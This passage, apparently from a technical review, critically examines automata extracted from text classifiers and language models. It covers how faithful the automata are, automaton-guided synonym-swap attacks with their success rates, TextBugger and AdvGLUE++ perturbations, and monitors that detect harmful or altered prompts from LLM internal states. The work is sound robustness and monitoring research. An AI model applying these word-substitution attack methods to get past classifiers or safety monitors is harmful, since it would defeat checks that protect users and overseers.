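E(σ)[i, j] = β · (Σₖ e^(−M[i, k]) · T(σ)[k, j]) / (Σₗ Σₖ e^(−M[i, k]) · T(σ)[k, l]) + (1 − β) · δ[i, j].

M[i, k] is the distance between the average predictions of states i and k, so e^(−M[i, k]) is larger when the states are more alike. The fraction pools the word's counts from all states and gives more influence to those similar to state i. δ[i, j] is 1 if i and j are the same state and 0 otherwise, so the last term keeps a share 1 − β of the weight on state i. Wei and colleagues set β to 0.3 after noting how often the network stays in the same state when it reads a word.

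They then adjust every matrix, including those of common words, to make up for some of the context that the grouping discards. A "static probability" α keeps part of the weight where it was:

Ê(σ) = α · Identity + (1 − α) · E(σ).

Their worked example has three states, with β = 0.5 and α = 0.2. The numbers in each cell are for moves to states 1, 2 and 3:

| State before the word | Counts | Weights after filling | With the static probability |
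|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 0 | 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 0.40, 0.60, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.40, 0.60, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.15, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.12, 0.28, 0.60 |

The third row is missing. State 3 is closer to state 1 than to state 2, so in this example counts from state 1 get twice the weight. The pooled counts are 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 for moves to state 1 and 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 for moves to state 2. Their shares are therefore 0.3 and 0.7. Multiplying by β gives 0.15 and 0.35, and the remaining 0.5 stays on state 3. Applying the static probability then reduces all three weights by a fifth and adds 0.2 to the weight of staying, so the row becomes 0.12, 0.28 and 0.60.

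The static probability also lets earlier words keep affecting the automaton's weights. With α = 0.4, the value for news, 60% of the weights after a word come from the automaton's move on that word, 24% from its move on the word before, and 9.6% from its move on the one before that.

With these settings, rare words have little effect. In a missing row of the news automaton, at least 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82% of the weight stays where it is. The similarity between states only modestly affects where the rest goes, because average predictions are probability distributions, which are never more than √2 apart, so the factor e^(−M) always lies between 0.24 and 1. If a word appears only once in the sample, the weight that moves goes to the same state in every missing row.

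If a common, decisive word is replaced with a rare synonym, such as "health" with "wellness", the automaton would probably lose most of the push towards the Health category. The network might lose it too, or it might respond to "wellness" much as it does to "health", because the two words have similar embeddings. In the second case, their outputs would start to differ. This follows from the formulas, but Wei and colleagues did not test it.

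### What each fix added

Wei and colleagues measured fidelity after each step. They also measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the automaton and the network give the same probabilities and increases the more those probabilities differ.

| Version of the automaton | Fidelity, news | Fidelity, comments | Divergence, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing rows left at zero | 26% | 57% | 0.25 |
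| Missing rows spread evenly | 60% | 86% | 0.21 |
| Missing rows filled from similar states | 80% | 91% | 0.10 |
| The same, plus the static probability | 82% | 92% | 0.13 |
| The same, plus altered training sentences | 84% | 94% | 0.12 |

Most of the improvement comes from filling in missing rows. On news, the choice between spreading the weight evenly and borrowing from similar states makes a difference of 20 percentage points. The automaton's output for ordinary titles therefore depends heavily on rows with no observations in the sample. Its output for titles with rarer words would depend on those rows even more.

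The static probability helped the automaton choose the same topic as the network, but moved the automaton's probabilities further from the network's. Only small values of α, 0.2 and 0.4, improved fidelity. The automaton is therefore a better guide to the network's confidence without this fix.

Adding states doesn't solve the problem either. When Wei and colleagues raised the number of states from 10 to 50, fidelity fell steadily for the automata that use zeros or even spreading, because the same counts were divided among more rows. The version that borrows from similar states kept its fidelity. Even the best news automaton disagrees with the network on 16% of test titles, about 1,300 of the 8,000.

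### Altered sentences as extra evidence

The last row of the table comes from running the network on more text. Wei and colleagues made new sentences from the training sentences using synonym replacement and dropout. Synonym replacement swaps each word, with probability 0.4, for one of the five words with the closest embeddings. Dropout turns each word that was not swapped into a special "unknown" word with probability 0.2. For example, "I really like this movie" can become "I [unknown] appreciate this movie".

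On average, a ten-word title gets four replacements and one or two unknown words, and fewer than one title in a thousand stays unchanged. The program then runs the network on the new sentences and adds the transitions to the counts. The counts then include how the network responds to "appreciate" after this opening and to a word outside its vocabulary. Including unknown words matters because the filling formula can't be used for a word that never occurs in the sample, since all its counts are zero.

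The replacements need not be true synonyms, because the automaton should match the network on any sensible sentence. Words with close embeddings often merely appear in similar contexts, so a replacement may change a sentence's correct topic, but the program records what the network does, whether or not it is correct.

On news, the altered sentences raised fidelity from 71% to 76% (both with the static probability) when the automaton filled missing rows with equal probabilities, but by only two percentage points when it filled them from similar states. This fits the idea that the altered sentences help mainly by supplying missing rows.

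Wei and colleagues altered only the sentences from which they built the automaton, and measured fidelity on the original test titles and comments. The two-point gain therefore shows that the automaton matches the network better on ordinary wording, but it isn't evidence that the match holds when the wording changes. An automaton whose transition counts include "appreciate" may well match the network better when somebody writes "appreciate" instead of "like". The researchers could have tested this by measuring fidelity on test titles altered by the same program.

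Such a test would still have covered only single-word swaps, the mildest kind of rewording. The automaton would also have had an advantage, because its training sentences came from the same program.

### Words as tables of transitions

The news automaton has 20,000 matrices, too many to read one by one, so Wei and colleagues use them to compare words. They write out the 1,600 entries of a word's matrix as a list and treat it as an embedding, which they call a transition matrix embedding. It reflects what the word does to one particular network, whereas an ordinary embedding reflects how people use the word in general. Two words with similar matrices should affect the network in similar ways.

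The matrices also give each word an influence score:

IS(σ) = Σᵢ u(i) · Σⱼ E(σ)[i, j] · (ρ(j) − ρ(i)).

Here ρ(i) is the average prediction in state i, and u(i) is how often the network is in that state. The score is the average change in the probability of each topic when the network reads σ. "Basketball" scores high for Sport, "apple" for both Business and Science and Technology, and "happy" for no topic in particular.

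The ten highest-scoring words for each topic are mostly what a reader would expect. For Health, they include "disease", "cancer" and "asthma", but "crackers" comes second, presumably because the training titles included several health stories about crackers. The list is useful for finding such words, but it doesn't show whether a title would stay in Health if "biscuits" replaced "crackers", because the score describes each word separately and averages over all the states.

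Rare words are a problem here too, because most rows in their matrices come from the filling formula, which mainly leaves the weight in place. Two rare words can then have similar matrices because the sample contains hardly any evidence about either. For the same reason, a rare word's matrix can be very different from that of a common synonym, even if the network treats the two words alike. The altered sentences reduce this problem by adding observations, but Wei and colleagues do not report how many observations each matrix is based on.

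To check that the embeddings contain useful information, Wei and colleagues used them as the starting embeddings for new networks on the same two tasks. These networks learned faster than networks that started with standard or random embeddings. However, the transition matrices came from a network that had already learned the task, so some advantage was to be expected.

### "Exercise", "sports" and other supposed synonyms

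The matrices can be used to find words that are close in ordinary meaning but affect the network differently. Wei and colleagues measured closeness in ordinary meaning with GloVe, a standard set of embeddings learned from which words occur near each other in large amounts of text. They call two words an adversarial pair if their GloVe embeddings are close but their transition matrices are far apart, and a collaborative pair if the reverse is true. "Therapy" and "rice" are a collaborative pair for the topic Health.

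The best example of an adversarial pair is "exercise" and "sports". The network assigns the test title "exercise helps her age swimmingly" to Health with a probability of 98.9%. If "sports" replaces "exercise", it assigns the title to Sport with a probability of 92.7%. A title about ageing well belongs in Health either way, so the second label looks like a mistake caused by a harmless change of wording. The matrices pointed to this pair, and the network did react differently to the two words.

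Wei and colleagues describe adversarial pairs in general as synonyms. Their own examples, one for each topic, don't support this:

| Topic | Pair | How the words are related |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | cup, cups | singular and plural |
| World | yemen, usa | two countries |
| US | wildfire, tsunami | two kinds of disaster |
| Business | wall, behind | no obvious relation in meaning |
| Health | exercise, sports | overlapping activities |
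| Entertainment | diana, williams | two names |
| Science and Technology | windows, open | words that often occur together |

Closeness in GloVe is too weak a test of whether swapping two words preserves meaning. Of the word pairs, only "cup" and "cups", and "exercise" and "sports", could often replace each other without changing what a title is about. "Yemen" and "usa" are close in GloVe because people write similar sentences about countries, but a classifier with separate topics for World and US news ought to treat them differently, so their different matrices show that the network has learned the task. "Wall" probably matters to the network because of Wall Street, where "behind" can't replace it.

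The limits that define the pairs also overlap. For the examples in the table, an adversarial pair must have a GloVe distance of at most 0.2 and a matrix distance of at least 0.01, while a collaborative pair must have a GloVe distance of at least 0.1 and a matrix distance of at most 0.012. Two words with a GloVe distance of 0.15 and a matrix distance of 0.011 would therefore count both as synonyms that the network treats differently and as unrelated words that it treats alike.

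### Attacks guided by the automaton

Wei and colleagues then used adversarial pairs to attack the networks on a larger scale. For each test sentence, a program replaced the one or two words with the largest influence scores. In the baseline, the replacements were GloVe neighbours. The guided attacks also required a matrix distance of at least 0.01 between the replacement and the original word. "Weak" pairs had to be closer in GloVe than "strong" pairs, with maximum distances of 0.15 and 0.18 for news. An attack succeeded if the network misclassified the altered sentence.

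| Replacement | News, one word | News, two words | Comments, one word | Comments, two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe neighbour | 17% | 22% | 6% | 11% |
| Weak adversarial pair | 34% | 46% | 11% | 23% |
| Strong adversarial pair | 44% | 59% | 15% | 25% |

With weak pairs, the attack succeeded about twice as often as the baseline. This is the study's best evidence that the automaton contains information about how the network reacts to changed wording, because choosing words by their matrices shouldn't help if the matrices are unrelated to the network's behaviour on altered titles.

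It is hard to say how much the matrices help the attack. The baseline uses GloVe neighbours, while the guided attack can use any word within the limit on meaning, so its replacements may be further from the original in meaning. A larger change of meaning would fool the network more often even if the matrices contributed nothing. The same problem affects the strong pairs, for which Wei and colleagues loosened the limit and the success rate rose again. A fairer baseline would use replacements at the same GloVe distance as the guided attack's, but with matrices similar to the original word's.

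Some attacks counted as successes may not have caused a mistake. If the program replaces "yemen" with "usa" and the network moves the title from World to US, the attack counts as a success, although the new label may be correct. Wei and colleagues say that even the strong pairs leave the correct label unchanged, but admit that these pairs change the meaning more and can cause grammatical problems. They describe no check by human readers. The figures therefore probably overstate how often a true synonym causes a mistake.

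The table gives only the network's answers on the altered sentences. Wei and colleagues do not report the automaton's, which is the main gap in the evidence on fidelity. If swapping two words changes the network's answer on 46 of 100 titles, and the automaton disagreed with the network on 16 of the originals, the automaton must change at least 30 of its own answers to agree on every altered title. It may do so, since the program chose words with different matrices. But a different matrix need not change the answer, and the automaton could also switch to a different topic than the network did.

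The attack also tests the automaton in only one direction, by finding words that the automaton treats differently and checking whether the network does too. A reader who relies on the automaton also needs to know that the network's answer stays the same when the automaton's does. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025) deals with this problem for networks that classify sequences of data values rather than text. When a small change to a sequence flips the extracted automaton's answer, its program runs the network on the changed sequence and reports a weakness only if the network's answer flips too. The paper warns that the network's answer may still flip even where the automaton's is guaranteed to be stable.

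### Later work drops the word matrices

Since 2023, members of the same group at Peking University have turned from recurrent networks to transformers. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (Zhang, Wei and Sun, 2024) adapts L* to small transformers but uses artificial languages, which have no synonyms.

Wei, Wu and Sun (2025), in *ReGA*, returned to natural text, this time to detect harmful prompts and conversations in large language models. They consider a separate transition matrix for every token infeasible with such large vocabularies. They also build their model from only 640 example texts, so nearly every row of every token's matrix would be missing. Instead they use a Markov chain, which has a single transition matrix for all tokens. The program reduces the language model's internal vector after each token to eight numbers and assigns it to one of 32 states. It then scores a text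 by how common its last few states are among safe examples, and by how usual the moves between them are.

This avoids missing rows for rare words, because no word has rows of its own, but it also means the chain can't explain individual words. For example, it can't show that "exercise" and "sports" have different effects. The chain also can't process a sentence without the language model, which has to supply the internal vector at every step. A synonym therefore affects the chain only through its effect on the model.

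On six open models, the detector had an average AUC of 0.975 for prompts and 0.985 for conversations, where 1 is perfect. It caught an average of 87% of harmful texts from other collections, but only 53% for the weakest model, Koala. These figures measure how well the detector separates harmful from safe text. The chain doesn't predict the language model's answers, so the figures don't measure fidelity on either original or reworded prompts.

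Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, keep one matrix per token and prove that a WFA can approximate a one-layer transformer on strings up to a chosen length. This guarantee would cover every rewording within that length, including rare words that a sample misses. But the method needs a table with a row and a column for every possible string. With the 20,317 words of the news titles, strings of at most two words would require more than 400 million rows and as many columns. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that such computational demands have kept them from trying the method on a real transformer.

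## Movie reviews altered to change a classifier's verdict

An automaton with one table of weights per word has little information about rare words. Dong and colleagues, who had found that query learning timed out on film reviews, built a probabilistic automaton that reads the states the network passes through instead of the words, so it needs no entry for any word. They also ran it on reviews that a program had altered to fool the network.

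### From words to clusters

Dong and colleagues trained LSTM and GRU networks to classify short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and IMDB as positive or negative. After each word, the network's internal state is a vector of 512 numbers. The extraction program groups these vectors from all the training reviews into clusters with k-means. It then writes each review as a trace, which consists of a start symbol, the cluster containing the network's state after each word, and the review's label.

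In their example, nine words of a review remain after the program has removed very common ones: "film rival live fine little amuse-bouche keep appetite whetted". With two clusters, the trace is

start, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, positive.

The network moves to cluster 0 at the word "fine" and stays there.

The original review denied that the film was a rival to another one, but removing common words from the text also removed the negation. A rewording that affects only the removed words can't change the output of the network or the automaton, even if it reverses the review's meaning.

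### Merging a tree of traces

The program arranges the traces in a tree. Each node stands for one way a trace can begin, and the program counts how many traces begin that way. In an example with 100 traces over the symbols a and b, 80 start with a. Of these, 50 continue with another a and 30 with b, so the two continuations have probabilities 0.625 and 0.375.

The full tree reproduces the training traces exactly but is far too large to read, so the program merges nodes. Two nodes n and m are compatible if they end in the same symbol and every possible continuation has a similar probability after both. "Similar" means that the probabilities differ by less than

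√(6ε · ln F(n) / F(n)) + √(6ε · ln F(m) / F(m)),

where F is the number of times a node occurs and ε is a constant, which Dong and colleagues set to 64. This is a very loose test for uncommon nodes. For a node that occurs 100 times, the first term alone is about 4.2, and two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The program therefore merges such a node with the first node it has kept that ends in the same cluster. If an unusual phrasing leads the network through an uncommon sequence of clusters, the automaton may treat that sequence like a common one.

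The number of clusters depends on how closely the user wants the automaton to match the network. The program starts with two clusters, builds an automaton and measures its fidelity. If the fidelity is too low, it adds a cluster and starts again, until the fidelity is high enough or time runs out.

### High fidelity, with help from the network

Dong and colleagues compared their automata with an older method that also clusters the network's states but keeps only the most frequent transitions. On the test reviews, their automata averaged 89% fidelity for Rotten Tomatoes, compared with 64% for the older method, and 96% for IMDB, compared with 62%. In a separate experiment, they set a target of 99% fidelity and a limit of 400 seconds. None of the automata reached that target on the test reviews. Fidelity for Rotten Tomatoes was 93% with the LSTM network and 92% with the GRU, and for IMDB it was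 95% and 86%.

These figures are not comparable with those for an automaton that reads words. This automaton can classify a new review only after the network has processed it and supplied the trace. The network computes its answer from the last vector in that trace, so the automaton starts with much of the information it is supposed to predict.

With two clusters, the automaton's answer depends only on the cluster of the review's last vector. The automata for the GRU networks then have five states, which must be the start, the two clusters and the two labels, because merged nodes must end in the same symbol. In the example above, the automaton gives a probability of 0.8463 for positive and 0.1537 for negative, and it would give the same probabilities for any other review that ended in cluster 0.

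As with the Markov chain of Wei, Wu and Sun, a synonym affects this automaton only through its effect on the network. If the synonym moves the network into a different cluster, the automaton can change its answer too. But a reader can't predict a new wording's effect from the diagram, because the diagram doesn't show which cluster a word leads to.

### A detector for altered reviews

Dong and colleagues altered the reviews with TextBugger, a program that finds the words that most affect a classifier's answer and changes them until the answer flips. They describe the changes as synonym replacements, although TextBugger can also misspell words. They do not report having human readers check that the altered reviews kept their meaning.

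They expected the automaton to be less decisive about altered reviews, because an attack typically changes a text just enough to push it over the boundary between the two verdicts. For each review x, their detector takes the label y that the network predicts and computes

T(x) = P(y) / P(other labels),

with both probabilities taken from the automaton. It flags the review as adversarial if T(x) is below a threshold. If the network calls the example review positive, the ratio is 0.8463 / 0.1537, or about 5.5. If the network called the same review negative, it would be about 0.18.

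The test used 1,000 original reviews and 1,000 altered ones for each collection. (The IMDB test set had only 933 reviews, so it can't have supplied all of the originals.) Here are the results for the GRU networks, with the size of each automaton:

| Clusters | States, Rotten Tomatoes | AUC, Rotten Tomatoes | States, IMDB | AUC, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.68 | 5 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 11 | 0.78 | 46 | 0.88 |
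| 6 | 18 | 0.82 | 46 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 12 | 0.84 | 567 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 48 | 0.85 | 1,505 | 0.92 |

The LSTM networks gave similar results, with best values of 0.85 and 0.93. The poor results with two clusters are unsurprising, because a five-state automaton can produce at most four different ratios, one for each combination of final cluster and predicted label.

On IMDB, enlarging the automaton from 46 states to 1,505 made almost no difference to how well it detected altered reviews. The larger automaton is too big for a person to read, and Dong and colleagues suspect that the merging algorithm failed to find a concise model. They also found that the AUC did not clearly follow the automaton's fidelity, so an automaton's fidelity on the original reviews was a poor guide to how well it could tell them from altered ones.

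### What a low ratio can mean

With two labels, the detector's ratio falls below 1 exactly when the automaton favours the opposite verdict from the network's. Disagreement between the two therefore helps the detector, so its AUC of 0.93 doesn't show that the automaton still describes the network on altered text.

Suppose every original review has a ratio of 20. If every altered review has a ratio of 2, the automaton agrees with the network on all of them, although less decisively. If every altered review has a ratio of 0.5, the automaton disagrees with the network on all of them. The AUC is 1 in both cases, but fidelity on the altered reviews is 100% in the first and 0% in the second. Dong and colleagues ran both the automaton and the network on the altered reviews, so they could have calculated this fidelity, but they report only the AUC.

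The network's own probabilities might have been enough to detect the attacks, since the network should also give a fairly low probability to its verdict on a text that has only just crossed the boundary. Du, Xie and colleagues noted in *DeepStellar* (2019) that an earlier detector already used the relatively low probabilities that classifiers give to adversarial inputs. Dong and colleagues do not compare their detector with this simpler one, so it is unclear what the automaton adds.

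The test also lacks harmless paraphrases. Every altered review was built to flip the verdict, so a detector that reacted to any unusual wording could have scored just as well. Ruling this out would have required a third group of reviews, reworded without changing the network's verdict. If the detector gave those reviews high ratios, that would show it responds to the attack and not to rewording in general.

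### Harmless changes to speech and images

Researchers have compared harmless and harmful changes more directly for speech and images. In *DeepCruiser*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2018) studied a speech recogniser built around an LSTM network. They reduced each internal vector to three numbers and divided the resulting space into boxes, which served as abstract states. They then made 100 variants of each of 100 recordings, for example by adding noise or slightly changing the volume, speed or pitch. The changes were meant to leave the speech equally clear to a human listener.

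For each variant, they compared the states the network visited with those it visited for the original. The overlap is the number of states visited in both cases, divided by the number visited in at least one. With 10 intervals along each dimension, more than 90% of the variants had an overlap of at least 0.3. With 100 intervals, more than 85% had an overlap of at most 0.1. Variants with less overlap tended to have more transcription errors.

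The fine grid has far too many states compared with the smallest possible DFA, because it separates recordings that a person would hear as the same sentence. The coarse grid makes the same network appear much more stable on the same recordings. The stability of an automaton's states under rewording can thus depend heavily on how finely the network's internal space is divided.

DeepStellar extended this work to two speech recognisers and two networks that classify handwritten digits. For the digits, Du and colleagues compared 10,000 harmless variants, such as slightly rotated or brightened images, with 10,000 adversarial ones. The harmless variants overlapped significantly more with their originals. This suggests that abstract states can distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones, at least for images. The film-review study did not compare harmless changes with adversarial ones.

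The speech results are less clear. A hundred original recordings visited 68% of the states in a coarse model. Adding 1,100 mildly altered recordings raised this to 74.5%, and adding 1,100 adversarial ones instead raised it to 74.1%, so reaching new states did not indicate an attack. In a finer model, the adversarial recordings did reach more new states, raising coverage to 35%, compared with 26% for the mildly altered ones.

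Du and colleagues also built a detector that uses overlap to compare an input with reference inputs to which the network gives the same answer. Its best AUC was 0.89 for speech and 0.97 for digits. With the finest grid, its AUC for speech dropped to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. This detector, too, only had to separate adversarial inputs from unaltered ones.

### One synonym at a time

In *Marble*, Du, Li and colleagues (2020) returned to text and built rewording into their automaton, which records how likely the network's output is to stay the same when a synonym replaces a word. For example, suppose "that" can become "the", "that" or "this", each with probability 1/3. If two of the three choices give the original output, the stability at that point is 2/3.

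The automaton stores an average for each combination of an abstract state and a group of synonyms. If the individual values differ too much from the average, the program splits the state in two. It uses k-means to separate high values from low ones, then fits a boundary between the corresponding network vectors. The states therefore depend on how the network reacts to changes of wording, whereas Dong and colleagues group vectors only by how close they are.

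Du and colleagues tested this on LSTM and GRU networks for news titles, toxic comments and film reviews. In each text, they replaced either the word that the automaton rated least stable, the one it rated most stable, or a random one. The table shows how often the network's answer changed:

| Word replaced | News titles | Toxic comments | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated least stable | 20.1% | 9.4% | 3.8% |
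| Random | 11.7% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Rated most stable | 4.2% | 2.2% | 1.1% |

The automaton's ratings helped identify both words whose replacement was likely to change the classifier's answer and words whose replacement was not, whereas the attacks by Wei and colleagues had tested only one of these uses. Replacing a word rated stable changed the answer less often than replacing a random word. The difference is small for film reviews because random replacements rarely changed the answer. The reviews average 256 words, so a single word usually matters little. The sample of news titles is also small, because Du and colleagues used only the 42 titles that a slower rival method could process.

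The synonyms were neighbours in GloVe, so some of the changed answers may again have been correct. Du and colleagues use the automaton only to estimate how often the answer will change. They don't test whether it predicts the network's new answer, so its fidelity on the altered texts is unknown.

Even on unaltered test texts, the automaton lacked an average of 40% of the transitions for news titles, 21% for film reviews and 11% for comments. It had these gaps even though it treated groups of synonyms as single symbols and, for film reviews, averaged about 8,500 states and 3.8 million transitions. A person couldn't read an automaton that large, so it serves more as a monitoring tool than as an explanation.

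### Forty states that people can use

In *DeepSeer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) aimed for readability instead. Their tool groups a GRU network's internal vectors into 40 states and displays them as a diagram. Clicking on a state shows the words and phrases that most often lead to it. The tool builds on DeepStellar but replaces the grid of boxes with a statistical clustering method, partly because a new text can produce a vector outside the grid, where no state exists. Clustering assigns every vector to a state, however unusual the wording, so the automaton always gives an answer, though it may be wrong.

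On ordinary test data, the 40-state automata agreed with their networks on 99.9% of comments in a toxicity task, 97.0% of Quora questions and 85.6% of news articles sorted into four topics. The toxicity figure may partly reflect uneven labels. About 92% of the training comments had the same label, so an automaton that always gave that label would probably have agreed with the network most of the time.

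Wang and colleagues also tested whether the states help people explain the network's errors. They gave 28 graduate students five misclassified texts and asked them to explain each error. Half used DeepSeer, and half used LIME, a common tool that scores the importance of individual words. The DeepSeer users gave 4.3 reasonable explanations on average, and the LIME users gave 1.9. One DeepSeer user noticed that "football" had moved the network towards the topic of sport, but that "UK" then moved it to world news, where it stayed.

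Someone who makes an observation like this might predict, for instance, that the article would be classified correctly if "England" replaced "UK". The students didn't have to make such predictions, and Wang and colleagues did not measure the automaton's agreement with the network on altered texts. Their results show that people can use a 40-state automaton to explain mistakes in existing texts. We don't yet know whether those explanations would still be right after a rewording.

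### Do clusters correspond to real states?

All these methods assume that network vectors in the same cluster mean roughly the same thing. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) call this the clustering hypothesis in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*. Their example is that two sentences with similar meanings but different wording should lead a network through the same clusters. They tested the hypothesis on artificial languages rather than on such sentences, because they knew the smallest correct automaton for each language and could check which of its states each vector belonged to.

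They gave each cluster an ambiguity score. If p(q) is the share of a cluster's vectors that belong to the true state q, and the automaton has N states, the score is

−Σ p(q) · log_N p(q), summed over the states q.

A cluster whose vectors all belong to one state scores 0, and a cluster spread evenly over all the states scores 1. If there are four true states, a cluster split equally between two of them scores 0.5.

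Muškardin and colleagues trained networks on 59 languages and kept the 1,350 that were at least 80% accurate. K-means with eight times as many clusters as true states produced perfectly unambiguous clusters for 58% of the networks. The mean ambiguity was 0.018, but the worst case was 0.67. They also trained a classifier with the true states as labels, and it separated the vectors perfectly for 91% of the networks. So in many of the failures, the network did keep the states apart, but k-means put the boundaries in the wrong places.

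Another clustering method, mean shift, gave unambiguous clusters for almost every network, but it sometimes did so by dividing about 2,500 vectors into as many as 1,500 clusters. A cluster of one or two vectors is almost certain to be unambiguous, but it explains very little. The fine grids for speech have the same weakness.

The hypothesis held up best for accurate networks. Clusters generally became less ambiguous as training made a network more accurate. Muškardin and colleagues trained most of their networks until they made no mistakes on validation data, whereas the film-review networks of Dong and colleagues classified only 77% to 84% of test reviews correctly. The clusters in the film-review networks are therefore likely to be more ambiguous, but nobody can measure this directly because film reviews have no known correct automaton.

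Dong and colleagues explain that the same cluster can behave differently depending on what came before it, so the program must then represent it with several states. The IMDB automaton had 1,505 states for ten clusters, or roughly 150 per cluster. Knowing that two wordings of a review put the network in the same cluster would therefore be little evidence that the network will treat the rest of the review the same way.

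## Changed style and word substitutions in Alpaca and Llama 2

The film-review automata are based on the states of recurrent networks. A transformer doesn't carry a single state from word to word, but it computes vectors for every token, and the sequence of these vectors can be used as a trace. In *LUNA*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2023) used such traces to build Markov chains and hidden Markov models (HMMs) of open language models, intended for a monitor that detects unusual input and false answers. They ran two seven-billion-parameter models, Alpaca and Llama 2, on sentences with a changed style and sentences with substituted words.

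### 180 ways to build a state model

A Llama model of this size has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each, so a single token can produce a vector of 131,072 numbers. Song and colleagues shorten these vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the vectors differ most and keeps only each vector's position along those directions. PCA doesn't consider what the directions mean, so if film reviews differ more in style than in sentiment, the first few directions may mostly describe style.

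The program then divides the reduced space into abstract states. A grid cuts each of k dimensions into m equal intervals, which gives mᵏ boxes. Ten intervals give 100,000 boxes in five dimensions and ten billion in ten dimensions. Alternatively, the program can group nearby vectors into clusters with k-means or a Gaussian mixture, which models the vectors as overlapping bell-shaped clouds.

To build a Markov chain, the program turns counts of moves between states into probabilities. It does the same for the words of the news automaton, but the Markov chain uses a single table for all tokens.

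An HMM treats the abstract states as visible symbols emitted by a second layer of 100, 200 or 400 unseen states. The standard Baum–Welch algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the probabilities to make the recorded traces more likely.

Song and colleagues tried these combinations:

| Division | Dimensions kept | Size | Further choice | Markov chains | HMMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 3, 5 or 10 | 5, 10 or 15 intervals per dimension | 1, 2 or 3 successive positions per state | 27 | 81 |
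| Clusters | 512, 1,024 or 2,048 | 200, 400 or 600 states | k-means or Gaussian mixture | 18 | 54 |

Each Markov chain has three HMM counterparts, one for each number of unseen states, which brings the total to 180.

The method for detecting altered text scores a sentence by the average probability of its transitions. Suppose state A leads back to itself with probability 0.8 and to state B with probability 0.2. A sentence with the trace A, A, A, B then scores (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.6. A low score means the language model moved between its states in ways that are rare in ordinary text. In one example, an ordinary sentence scores 0.78 and a sentence in Shakespearean style scores 0.34.

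The score doesn't measure fidelity, since it doesn't predict the language model's answer. It also doesn't identify the states the model visited. If C and D are two other states with the same probabilities as A and B, a sentence with the trace C, C, C, D also scores 0.6, although it shares no state with the first sentence.

### More dimensions, less stable states

Of the twelve measures that Song and colleagues use to judge a state model, two are especially relevant to changes of wording. The first is coverage, which, despite its name, is better when it is lower:

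coverage = unseen abstract states / all abstract states.

On a grid, a state is unseen if it lies outside the grid's range. With clusters, a vector is unseen if it lies farther from the centres than any training vector did. Low coverage means the model can usually place new text in a familiar state.

The second measure is sensitivity:

sensitivity = test vectors that change state after a shift smaller than ε / all test vectors.

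Here ε is a small distance, and a low value again counts as good.

Keeping more dimensions improved coverage in eight of ten combinations of model and task, but generally made sensitivity worse. Song and colleagues explain that the extra dimensions preserve more of the original information, including noise and irrelevant detail. On a grid, extra dimensions also add boundaries that a small shift can cross. If the shift has a 5% chance of crossing a boundary in each dimension, independently of the others, the chance that the vector leaves its box in k dimensions is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 14% with three dimensions, 23% with five and 40% with ten. Some of the gain in coverage may come from the formula itself, because it divides by the number of states, which increases greatly with each added dimension.

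Their charts rank the settings without giving values, so it is unclear how much stability was lost. However, the extra dimensions did little for detection. In a separate experiment, the AUC was low with one dimension but showed no clear trend between ten dimensions and the full vector.

Low sensitivity doesn't guarantee stability under rewording. Across the settings, sensitivity had almost no correlation with the AUC for altered text (between −0.09 and 0.07). The sensitivity measure uses tiny shifts in a vector, whereas a synonym changes the input and may move the vector much farther. A measure for rewording would count how often the vectors of a sentence and its paraphrase fall into different states.

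### Ten restyled versions and five attacks

Both sets of altered sentences come from *DecodingTrust* (2023), a collection of tests for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The first set contains 873 film-review sentences and ten restyled versions of each, 8,730 in total. Some versions change individual words and others paraphrase the whole sentence, for example in Shakespearean English. *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety tests that uses the same kinds of change, includes a misspelled sentence that begins "althou laced with humor and a few fenciful touches". It generates whole-sentence paraphrases either by always picking the most probable word or by sometimes picking a less probable one.

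The second set, AdvGLUE++, has 11,484 items from three tasks: judging sentiment, deciding whether two questions are duplicates, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Five attack programs changed individual words. TextBugger, which Dong and colleagues used on film reviews, introduced typos here. The other four chose substitutes that had similar embeddings, fit the context, came from a knowledge base, or were found by an optimisation method.

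Each attack aims to change the answer of Alpaca, Vicuna or StableVicuna while preserving the meaning. The attacks used on Llama 2 were all designed for these other models, so some may have left its answer unchanged.

### Half the settings, and a few good ones

Song and colleagues first tested whether transition probabilities differed significantly between ordinary and altered text. About half of the settings showed a significant difference for each model and each kind of alteration, but with thousands of sentences, even a slight difference can be significant.

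They then calculated the AUC for the settings that had passed:

| Altered text | Language model | Mean AUC | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restyled | Alpaca | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Restyled | Llama 2 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Attacked | Alpaca | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Attacked | Llama 2 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

The averages leave out the other half of the settings, which makes the method look better than it is. The significance test and the AUC both depend on how often a value from one group exceeds a value from the other, so settings that failed the test probably had AUCs close to 0.5. If their AUCs were all exactly 0.5, the four averages over all 180 settings would be about 0.53, 0.57, 0.55 and 0.56.

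The best values are much higher, but they come from very different state models, chosen after seeing the results. For restyled text and Llama 2, the best chain had 200 clusters in 2,048 dimensions. For attacks on Alpaca, it used a ten-dimensional grid with more than a hundred billion boxes. The test sentences contain far fewer tokens than the grid has boxes, so almost all the boxes must be empty. A chain this fine works more like a list of familiar vectors than a description a person could read.

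Song and colleagues suggest that users who don't know the best setting in advance rank the settings by quality measures that correlate with the AUC. For Alpaca, the chains chosen this way had an AUC of 0.62 on restyled text and 0.75 on attacked text. Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because the correlations came from the same experiments.

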